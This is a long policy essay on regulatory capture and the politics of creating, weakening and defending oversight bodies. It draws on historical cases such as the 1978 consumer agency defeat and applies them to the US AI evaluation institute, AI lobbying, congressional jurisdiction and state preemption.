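In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. This challenged the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Only the state can legally force people to do things, and an industry can profit from that power. It may seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on rival products or controls on prices. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

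Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Trucks competed best over short distances, so he expected railroads to press hardest for tight limits in states where the average rail journey was short. He expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads were good. His formula was:

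> weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average rail haul) + d × (percentage of good roads)

For four-wheel trucks, all three factors worked as he predicted. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. The formula fit much less well for six-wheel trucks, explaining only about a quarter of the variation among states.

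The pattern matches the railroads' interests, but that does not prove the railroads obtained the limits. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object to inferring capture from who benefits. Almost every rule makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some. A company may gain from a rule through luck or an official's mistake.

They define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove it, a researcher has to state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused a good part of the move. They accept that this strict test will miss some real cases, but think false accusations are now more common.

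They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regulator. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation but not eliminated them, so the agency needs to be repaired rather than closed.

Defining the public interest is the hardest part. According to ProMarket, Carpenter has suggested defining it by the laws that Congress passed and courts upheld. That works for an agency with a clear statute, but not for a privacy agency that Congress never created or for the US AI institute, which has no statute.

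An industry may also prefer a weak overseer to none. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, but that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Writers on capture have quoted his letter ever since, though Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one lawyer expected, not what the commission did. Still, the letter gives reason not to treat a company's support for an oversight body as proof of good intentions, or its opposition as proof of capture.

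### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory was misguided. In the late 1970s he sent students to find out how regulatory agencies actually worked, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. He used their studies of nine agencies to develop a typology based on whether a policy's costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

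| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: an organized minority resists a gain for the public |
| **Many pay** | Client politics: a small group gains quietly at everyone's expense | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organize |

Stigler's airlines are an example of client politics. Entrepreneurial politics is named after the entrepreneur who has to mobilize the public when each person gains only a little, as the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader did for car safety.

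Privacy regulation is mostly entrepreneurial in Wilson's scheme, because everyone would gain a little from it and companies that trade in data would lose a lot. Senator Ervin was the entrepreneur in 1974, and the campaign lost momentum when he retired. But the scheme needs adjusting for that year, because federal agencies, rather than companies, were the organized minority with the most to lose.

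AI evaluation is harder to classify because the burden on developers depends on the institute's powers. If the government could delay a launch, a handful of developers would bear a heavy burden for the benefit of the whole public, which is entrepreneurial politics. A voluntary institute puts little burden on them and gives them free expert testing, so it looks more like client politics. Giving such an institute the power to block a model could therefore turn some of its supporters into opponents.

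*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching text on political analysis, replaces Wilson's question about who bears the costs with one about who has organized, on the grounds that costs and benefits are partly the result of politics. The second question fits AI better in 2026, because dozens of groups now lobby full time for safer models, even though the public's gain from them is still spread across many people.

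### The consumer agency that business defeated

The best evidence that industry can block an oversight body comes from outside technology. From the late 1960s, consumer groups asked Congress for an agency to argue their case inside the government. By the final vote, its sponsors had reduced it to an Office of Consumer Representation. According to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > House > Vote 747*, the office could have joined other agencies' proceedings, gone to court for consumers and collected complaints, and would have expired after five years. It could not have regulated or fined anyone. Its planned budget was $15 million a year.

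The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 74 to 4 in 1970, and Senate filibusters later stopped two versions that the House had passed by wide margins (Cohen 2010, *Is It Time for Another Round of Consumer Protection?*). Both chambers passed a bill in 1975, but President Ford said he would veto it. Jimmy Carter then won the presidency promising to support the agency, and polls showed that the public favored it by two to one. On February 8, 1978, the House nevertheless voted 227 to 189 against creating it.

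Business groups had spent the decade organizing. The heads of large companies founded the Business Roundtable in 1972, and by 1978 a Consumer Issues Working Group had more than 400 corporate and trade association members. They argued that competition already protected consumers, and that a new agency would add bureaucracy and raise prices. The historian Lawrence Glickman writes in *Consumer Protection Redux* that small-town newspapers often printed the lobby's press releases word for word. A service working for the Business Roundtable sent ready-made editorials and cartoons to 3,800 newspapers and counted about 2,000 printings.

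The US Chamber of Commerce publicized a poll in which 81 percent opposed a new agency. The question asked about adding one "on top of all the other agencies", and the Library of Congress judged it biased.

The reporter Haynes Johnson (1978) recounted in *A Carter Issue Turns on Him* that the National Association of Manufacturers urged its members to telephone their representatives on the day of the vote. House Speaker Tip O'Neill said he had not seen such extensive lobbying in 25 years. The next morning, the association told its members that "business deserves all the credit".

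Lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their victories, and Johnson lists other causes of the defeat. Carter was busy with energy policy and the Panama Canal, his staff lobbied poorly, and Nader had antagonized some members. Carter had also campaigned against bureaucracy, which made it awkward to ask for a new agency. More than 100 Democrats voted no. One of them, Nick Rahall of West Virginia, asked why taxpayers should fund another agency to do "what existing federal agencies ought to be doing now" (Office of Congressman Nick Rahall, 1978).

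Timing may have mattered too. House leaders had postponed the vote from November to February, and supporters later listed ten members who had promised their votes in November but did not vote for the bill. Reversing the 38-vote defeat would have taken 20 switches, but the contest may have been closer than the final margin. Some members voted no only once they saw that the bill was lost, and on the morning of the vote the business side expected to win by just eight.

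Industry very probably blocked the agency in 1978. It clearly intended to, it ran a huge campaign, and members of Congress who had supported the idea turned against it even though public opinion had not changed. Whether this was capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense depends on what was in the public interest, which is the first part of their test. Polls suggest the public wanted the agency, but Rahall's objection also reflected a reasonable view of the public interest.

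### Why business did not need to fight the privacy agency

No campaign of this size preceded the defeat of Ervin's privacy commission in 1974, by which time the bill no longer covered private companies.

Business did not fight the small privacy boards proposed in the 1980s and early 1990s, which would mainly have overseen the government's own files. The consumer office had a much wider reach. It could have intervened in any federal decision that affected consumers, so nearly every industry had a reason to fight it. The boards' lack of power to punish companies does not alone explain the difference, since the consumer office could not punish anyone either.

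The consumer vote may still have hurt the privacy campaign. Carter's administration was studying the proposal for a permanent privacy board when the House rejected the consumer agency, and in 1979 it left the board out of its plans. Carter had just lost a vote over "another bureaucracy" and had good reason not to propose one. The timing is the only evidence that the defeat influenced him, but if it did, business helped to stop the privacy board without campaigning against it.

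The privacy agencies proposed since 2019 would have had power to write rules and impose fines, so companies had much more reason to fear them. But the bills to create them failed without a floor vote, so companies never had to defeat one publicly.

Opponents often find it easier to weaken an oversight body's mandate than to block the body entirely. In California, industry's objections led legislators to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047. The spine surgeons' campaign helped push the federal health research agency to stop writing guidelines. In both cases, opponents wanted to remove one specific power.

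### Company influence on AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is likely in AI because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise turn to those same companies for it.

For an early study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts what capture of AI policy would look like. The experts worried mainly about regulation that was missing, too weak or focused on the wrong goals. This is nearly the opposite of Stigler's airline case, in which the companies benefited from a strong regulator. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews took place before Trump returned to office,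 and they recorded experts' beliefs without testing whether any policy had changed.

Two later studies looked for more direct evidence. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched news articles published around large international AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the techniques to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News reports can show what companies tried to do, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it worked, which is what Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

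Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested for one form of industry capture, information capture, in which companies gain control by flooding officials with technical material. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

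Tran and colleagues found little support for the claim that public comments alone let industry capture AI policy. But a company with good access to officials may not need to add many footnotes to its public comment, and the study did not cover private meetings or campaign donations. Tran and colleagues also cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about safety can steer governments toward voluntary standards that suit AI companies.

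*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that an AI regulator would likely face pressure from other groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers, health care providers and media companies. This is a fair objection to treating AI developers as the only special interest. But it applies mainly to a regulator that can restrict AI, since a lawyer who wants to keep AI out of legal work has little to gain from an institute that only tests models.

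Companies' political spending has grown quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million. Larger sums went into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in initial commitments. It supports candidates who favor light, nationally uniform AI rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

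The AI industry is not united. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. This fight has mostly been about binding rules, especially state rules, rather than whether the federal government should have a testing institute.

### Why would a developer ask for more testing?

Some in the industry have called for the US institute to have more resources, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to be rid of it. The institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the British institute receives. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support, ABC News reported. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, made a similar complaint about resources in February 2026.

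One possible reason is that companies are more convincing when they say a model is safe if government testers have tried to break it. The tests are also useful in themselves, as OpenAI learned with ChatGPT Agent.

Another explanation is that developers prefer voluntary testing to binding rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. A better-funded institute would make that bargain easier to defend. The bargain resembles the one Olney recommended to the railroads, except that the institute does real testing.

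The institute's testers need a developer's permission to see its next model, so they also have a reason not to embarrass the developer with their findings. This could explain why companies do not fear the institute, but there is no public evidence that its staff have softened a finding to keep access.

The preference for voluntary testing best explains OpenAI's position, because it accounts for both the request for funding and the opposition to California's bill. The request could still be sincere, since a company can want good tests and also want to decide when they happen. The clearest way to distinguish the motives would be to see whether developers still supported the institute if a bill let it demand models for testing.

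### Has industry steered the US institute?

The institute's original mission was to test models, develop the science and share what it learned, which gives a rough standard for the public interest. Policy has moved away from that standard since June 2026, when the institute stopped publishing most of its reports. This arguably meets the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test.

The evidence on the third part points to the White House rather than the industry. Administration officials ordered the pause, and they had earlier forced out a director over his time at Anthropic, which would be unlikely if that company controlled the institute. American developers may well have welcomed the silence about their models, but that does not show that they caused it.

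The institute's new mission of June 2025 included resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Many of those companies wanted this, but showing that they brought it about would require evidence such as drafts, meeting records or testimony from officials.

### Who defended the bodies that survived

The bodies that survived attack had defenders who could use their work. Unions, members of Congress from places with recent accidents, and the chemical industry's own trade association defended the Chemical Safety Board. Medical and hospital associations defended the health research agency. The Office of Technology Assessment had many admirers, but few would risk a larger piece of legislation to keep it.

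The number of groups in a coalition is a poor measure of its strength. According to Cohen, more than 200 consumer groups, unions and other organizations backed Nader's committee for the consumer agency, but the campaign failed. In 2009 a coalition of about the same size, Americans for Financial Reform, campaigned for a consumer agency limited to financial products, and Congress created it in 2010 as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

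The later campaign came soon after a financial crisis, when Democrats held large majorities, and it had a narrower target. Opponents could no longer argue that the market was protecting borrowers, and most other industries had less to fear than in 1978. But the bureau remained vulnerable, and in 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff.

### The coalition for AI evaluation

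AI evaluation has an unusually wide range of actual and potential supporters, who want different things from it.

| Group | What it wants from testing | What it is likely to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Security officials | Early warning of models that help with cyberattacks or weapons | Publishing sensitive results |
| Developers | Expert tests and one federal contact | Compulsory access or delays to a launch, for some of them |
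| Safety groups | Independent tests and binding standards | Voluntary testing as a substitute for regulation |
| Software companies and other users of standards | Agreed benchmarks and guidance | Costly or frequently changing requirements |
| State governments | Evidence that helps them enforce their own laws | A federal law that overrides those laws |

In February 2026 Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would write the US institute into law. *Future of AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Young, 2026) collects endorsements from several parts of this coalition. The software trade association liked the guidance and benchmarks the institute could write and hoped they would help sell American technology abroad. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, praised the bill's voluntary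 standards. Two groups that campaign for AI safety, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also supported the bill.

Seven months later, both of those groups asked for much more. On September 16, 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, they and 18 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders. They wanted government rather than the companies to set binding safety standards, independent audits to be compulsory, and states to remain free to pass stronger laws. They argued that voluntary commitments give the public only as much information as companies choose to share.

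The signers came from different political traditions. They included Common Sense Media, the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Public Citizen, whose lobbyists asked consumers in 1977 to send Congress nickels in support of the consumer agency, according to The Harvard Crimson. Bores also signed.

The safety groups did not name the institute, and their demands do not require it to do the audits. A senator could give them most of what they wanted by creating a new regulator and leaving the institute as it is. They are therefore less certain to defend the institute than their support for the February bill suggests.

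Their demands also conflict with those of the trade groups. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies fought SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it could make developers liable for failing to foresee and block harmful uses of a model. A binding federal standard would face the same objection. The trade groups are right that a developer cannot predict everything its customers will do, but that is a much stronger argument against liability than against letting government testers see a model before release.

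Secrecy also divides the coalition, because security officials can use a classified result immediately, while a state attorney general, a business choosing a model or a safety group cannot use it at all. Publishing selected findings, as Britain does, would give each of them some results they could use.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a broader compromise in June 2026, a draft called the Great American AI Act. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Young-Cantwell bill had won support from both a software trade group and AI safety campaigners, probably because it strengthened the institute without requiring them to agree on binding rules for companies.

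## Do fights over jurisdiction explain the failures?

The Young-Cantwell bill may please both industry and safety campaigners, but it also needs the agreement of people who already control parts of AI policy. A new oversight body can threaten their jurisdiction. If the body answers to one congressional committee, other committees lose hearings and bills. Existing agencies may lose staff and powers. The president's staff may have to deal with an official who can publish awkward findings, and states may lose the right to enforce their own laws.

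### How committees gain and defend subjects

House and Senate rules assign subjects to committees in broad terms, so several committees can often claim the same bill. In the House, for example, Energy and Commerce covers "foreign commerce generally", Foreign Affairs covers "international economic policy", and Ways and Means covers "reciprocal trade agreements", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes*. The report quotes one House chairman as saying, "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs."

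David King argued in *Turf Wars* (1997) that the boundaries between congressional committees' jurisdictions move all the time, and not only during occasional reforms, as political scientists used to think. Legislators looking for an electoral advantage write bills on new subjects, and the House parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises the Speaker, works out which committee should get the ambiguous ones. King's earlier article, *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (1994), compared these decisions to common law, which judges build up case by case. He found that committees gained jurisdiction through these decisions and not through formal changes to the rules.

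One referral can matter for decades. Similar bills normally go to the same committee, and if the bill becomes law, later amendments usually do too, according to the House guide *House Committee Referrals*. The parliamentarian may also consider which committee the bill's sponsor sits on, so a legislator has some control over where a bill goes. Here is an invented example:

A member of the House Science Committee wants the government to test AI models. She writes her bill as a measurement research program at NIST, so it goes to her own committee. If she had written the same tests into a consumer protection rule, the bill would have gone to Energy and Commerce.

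*Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes*, a 2011 paper by the economist John de Figueiredo, builds a mathematical model of fights over committee jurisdiction and examines it using internet copyright and other intellectual property bills from 1999 and 2000. In the model, legislators sometimes propose a policy they like less because it will bring the bill to their own committee. Policies also tend to come out more moderate when committees fight over them, so a fight over jurisdiction can change a law's content without preventing its passage.

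### Many privacy laws and many committees

The United States has many narrow privacy laws, and *Is There Any Way Forward for Privacy Legislation in the United States?* (Gellman, 2025) traces several to the committees that wrote them.

| Law | Committees | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, 1970 | Banking | Rights over credit reports, which took several amendments to become effective |
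| Privacy Act, 1974 | Government affairs | Rules for federal agencies, with one major amendment, in 1988 |
| Student records law, 1974 | Education, after a Senate floor amendment | Unworkable at first, so Congress almost completely rewrote it |
| Cable Communications Policy Act, 1984 | Commerce | Privacy rules inside a larger bill that the industry wanted |
| Video Privacy Protection Act, 1988 | Judiciary | Penalties and lawsuits, without a regulator |
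| Health insurance law (HIPAA), 1996 | Health, finance and others | Congress missed its own deadline for a privacy law, so the health department wrote rules |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, 1999 | Banking | Weak rules for banks, in Gellman's view |

Each committee wrote rules for the part of the economy it already oversaw, and none could cover privacy as a whole. Gellman writes that the Judiciary Committee could not offer a proper regulatory system even for video rentals. A general privacy agency is therefore hard to create, because its sponsor needs help from several committees that have each written their own law.

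But Gellman adds that Congress rarely reforms its old privacy laws even when only one committee has jurisdiction. The Privacy Act, for example, belonged to one committee in each chamber. Those committees could have revived the permanent privacy board at any time after 1977, so divided jurisdiction can't explain why they didn't.

The cable law also shows a way around the problem. A Commerce Committee staff member who had worked for the Privacy Protection Study Commission had enough influence to add privacy rules to a bill that was already advancing. Cable companies accepted the rules as a minor concession to get the rest of the law.

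### The proposed Senate committee on AI

AI has spread across congressional committees even faster than privacy did. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees NIST and has approved bills that would write the US institute into law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). The Senate's homeland security committee has advanced its own bill on AI risks. In June 2026 the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee passed a package of ten AI bills.

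In September 2026 two Democratic senators proposed bringing AI issues under a single committee. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico said Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a select committee, one set up for a particular purpose, with leaders from both parties and the power to subpoena witnesses. It would start work in the next Congress and produce legislative recommendations (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

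The idea became part of a leadership contest after Democrats won both chambers in November. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, faced a challenge from Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men suggesting a select committee that would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Senate Democrats were by then debating how to regulate AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

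Van Hollen replied with a different plan. He wanted a bipartisan joint committee, more oversight by the existing committees, and the return of the Office of Technology Assessment (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been preparing an AI agenda for months with the incoming Democratic committee chairs.

All of these plans are cautious about jurisdiction. Most open conflicts between committees concern the power to send bills to the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*, while overlaps in oversight are broader and more common. Gallego's committee would investigate and recommend, and Hickenlooper's would work alongside the existing ones. Existing chairs would have less power to lose, but their committees would presumably still handle the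 bills. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would probably be one of the most important legislators in handling them. She had already published her own AI safety framework, which included a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy controlled most nuclear legislation in Congress. Critics came to think it was too close to the nuclear program it oversaw, and Congress eventually divided its work among several committees. A single powerful AI committee could move faster than several committees sharing the work, but AI companies would have fewer people to win over.

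### Agencies that already do part of the work

A new privacy agency would take over work that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wants to keep. In May 2019, the FTC asked Congress for a national privacy law that the FTC would enforce. Six months later, Representatives Eshoo and Lofgren proposed giving that job to a new agency. There is no clear evidence that the FTC stopped their bill, but using an existing agency was easier for Congress than creating one. The comprehensive privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 both relied on the FTC for enforcement.

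Agencies at first divided AI testing sensibly. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024. It has classified information and weapons specialists that NIST lacks. That November the US institute set up a task force to coordinate testing with the energy, defense and homeland security departments, among others.

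By 2026 the agencies' roles were less clear. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), President Trump's June executive order gave the National Security Agency the lead in testing models' hacking abilities, although the US institute was already running such tests. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put the Energy Department in charge of a new compulsory testing program.

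This competition has made the institute somewhat less important, but no rival agency is known to have tried to close it. The greater danger may be that nobody has clear responsibility. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, warns that unless Congress acts, the White House and security agencies will deal with dangerous models case by case, using powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as the export controls applied to Fable 5.

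The White House's plan in October to move three of the institute's officials may have been about policy as well as control. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which suggests a fight over control. But Bullock wrote in July that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, while some of his cabinet colleagues were starting to take them more seriously. White House officials who shared those concerns would have had good reason to want the testers closer, although none is known to have said so.

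### Why preemption became the price of a federal body

Preemption became part of the bargain because supporters of federal AI rules and opponents of state rules each needed the other's votes. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, made preventing "burdensome state AI regulations" one of five pillars of his AI plan, Roll Call (2025) reported. But preemption had already failed on its own in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on many state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban would have replaced those laws with essentially nothing, as Bullock points out. After that defeat, supporters of preemption had to offer something in return for votes.

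Representative Jay Obernolte, who had supported the ban, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a new bill. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have written the US institute into law and made it a regulator. In exchange, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

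Much of the argument was about how broadly to read those words. Bullock expected judges to look at what a state law did, whatever its sponsors called it. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law protected from such state rules. By the same reasoning, a state law about AI products might be invalid if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models.

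Bullock concluded that the draft would almost certainly override laws in Texas and Colorado as well as the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It might also override state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots. He thought the federal half of the bargain was the best plan yet proposed, but that the draft as a whole would do more harm than good.

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the draft also lost support in Trahan's own party, where a leading House Democrat undercut it.

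Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. The bill would override new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally let states regulate how people use AI. According to Daniel King, Bullock then called it the best AI safety bill introduced so far. Bullock's change of mind suggests that the dispute over state powers was real and that a compromise could settle some of it.

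The sponsors dropped the US institute from the bill when they cut a draft of nearly 300 pages down to its core and gave the oversight work to a new under secretary of commerce. Daniel King argues that Congress should support the institute separately. That might well be easier, because a voluntary testing body doesn't duplicate state regulation, and companies have no need to demand preemption in return.

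By early December, after the Democrats' midterm victory, the main proposals had changed again. There were now three: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer. Leaving those laws in place removes the states' main objection, but also the main reason for companies and many Republicans to support a federal regulator. Trump will still be president during the next Congress and can veto any of these bills.

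### Bodies created despite the rivalry

Committees, agencies and states compete over almost every subject, so rivalry alone can't explain why some bodies fail. Sometimes a government avoids the fight. The Commerce Department set up the US institute in 2023 without a new law, so no committee had to approve it. The Office of Technology Assessment took no bills away from committees and gave their chairs a new source of advice.

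Other new bodies took substantial powers from existing agencies. In 2002, a little over a year after the September 11 attacks, Congress combined all or part of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. The House used a temporary committee to assemble the bill. After the financial crisis, the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over powers from seven agencies. In both cases, a disaster had made delay seem worse than losing jurisdiction.

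Congress was less willing to reorganize itself. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. A year earlier, David King had advised a House panel to reform committee jurisdictions by locking three experts on procedure in a room and promising to adopt whatever they recommended (*Statement by Professor David C. King*, 2003).

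The privacy commission of 1974 failed even though it threatened almost no one's jurisdiction except the executive branch's control over its own files.

### Is turf a cover for disagreement about policy?

A legislator who dislikes a bill may find it more polite to say that the wrong committee has it. De Figueiredo's model implies that a legislator can also adopt a policy in order to win control of a bill. It is therefore hard to tell from public statements whether a legislator is motivated by policy or by jurisdiction.

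The evidence that fights over jurisdiction are the main obstacle for AI is fairly weak. In *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, Faisal (2026) blames fights between committees, not policy. But by his own account, the New York Times report he relies on also gave the slow pace of legislating as a cause.

There is plenty of evidence of real disagreement among lawmakers over AI. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for Congress to act immediately. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) also found little agreement among lawmakers about what to do.

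Cases in which committees were not fighting over jurisdiction are a better test, and in those cases legislation was still delayed or failed. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but disagreement over preemption kept Obernolte from finding a Democratic partner for months. The same committee approved the 2022 privacy bill almost unanimously, but the bill then failed over state powers and weak enforcement. Senate Commerce has clear authority over NIST and has approved bills to make the US institute permanent, but none has become law. Moving all AI bills to one committee would not have settled any of these disputes.

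The conflict between federal and state power is different because jurisdiction and policy are largely the same issue in it. A Californian who defends her state's privacy law is protecting both the state's authority and the stronger rules it chose. A select committee could draft a compromise, but its members would still have to decide how much power to leave to the states.

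## What legal mandate makes an evaluation body harder to remove?

Legislators writing an oversight body's mandate often need votes from people who want the body to fail. The political scientist Terry Moe built a theory on this in the essay *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), which begins with the sentence "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

Moe argued that an agency's opponents help to design it. Opponents may be too weak to stop the bill, but its sponsors need some of their votes, so the opponents can ask for features that will slow the agency down, such as extra appeals or duties divided among several offices. The agency's supporters worry that a hostile government will take over the agency after the next election, so they write detailed duties, procedures and deadlines into the law, which restrain a friendly government just as much as a hostile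 one.

One of Moe's examples was the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. Consumer groups distrusted the Nixon administration and won an independent commission whose members served seven-year terms. But the law required the commission to invite outsiders, including trade associations, to draft safety standards before it could write its own. Its first standard, for swimming-pool slides, took until 1976, and a court struck down parts of it two years later. Congress dropped this requirement in 1981.

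Fixed terms are one form of political insulation, which means any design feature that limits a president's or minister's control of a body. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), David Lewis found that insulated US agencies lasted longer than others.

Insulation may not be the only reason that insulated agencies last longer. A coalition strong enough to win a separate board and fixed terms is probably also strong enough to defend the agency later. Lewis's data also end in 1997, when presidents generally accepted that they could not dismiss members of independent commissions at will.

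### What protection from dismissal is still worth

That protection rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let Congress limit the reasons a president may dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Those reasons are inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, without citing any of these reasons.

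Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump could keep her out of office while the case continued, and it agreed to consider overruling the 1935 decision. At the hearing that December, most justices seemed to favor the president. The Court also agreed to consider whether judges can reinstate a dismissed official at all. If they can't, a commissioner who wins in court may get only back pay.

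Two months before the *Slaughter* order, the Court had let Trump remove three Democrats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The protection from removal that consumer groups won in 1972 had lasted more than fifty years, but it failed within three months of the first serious challenge.

After these orders, drafters can't count on a clause restricting dismissal to keep an official in office. It may still make a president hesitate, and it is easier to defend for some bodies than others. In 2020 the Court described the 1935 rule as covering expert boards that do not hold substantial executive power. A board that only tests AI models would fit that description better than one that can fine companies.

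### A weak investigator: the National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board opened in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which gave it money and administrative help. The department also regulated the airlines, so reporting honestly on an accident could require the board to blame the department that funded it.

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the Federal Aviation Administration settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

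Later that year, Congress passed a law separating the Transportation Safety Board from the department. The law stated that an accident investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. The board could not order repairs, but the law required the secretary of transportation to answer each of its recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than four-fifths of its recommendations.

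The law also requires the board to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, so closing it would leave an obvious gap the next time an airliner crashed. Its members have been less secure. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, although the law protects board members from removal in nearly the same words as it protects trade commissioners. The board still had enough members to keep working.

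### A strong licensor: the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has much stronger powers. Parliament created it in 1990 to license fertility clinics and research on human embryos, and doing this work without a license is a crime.

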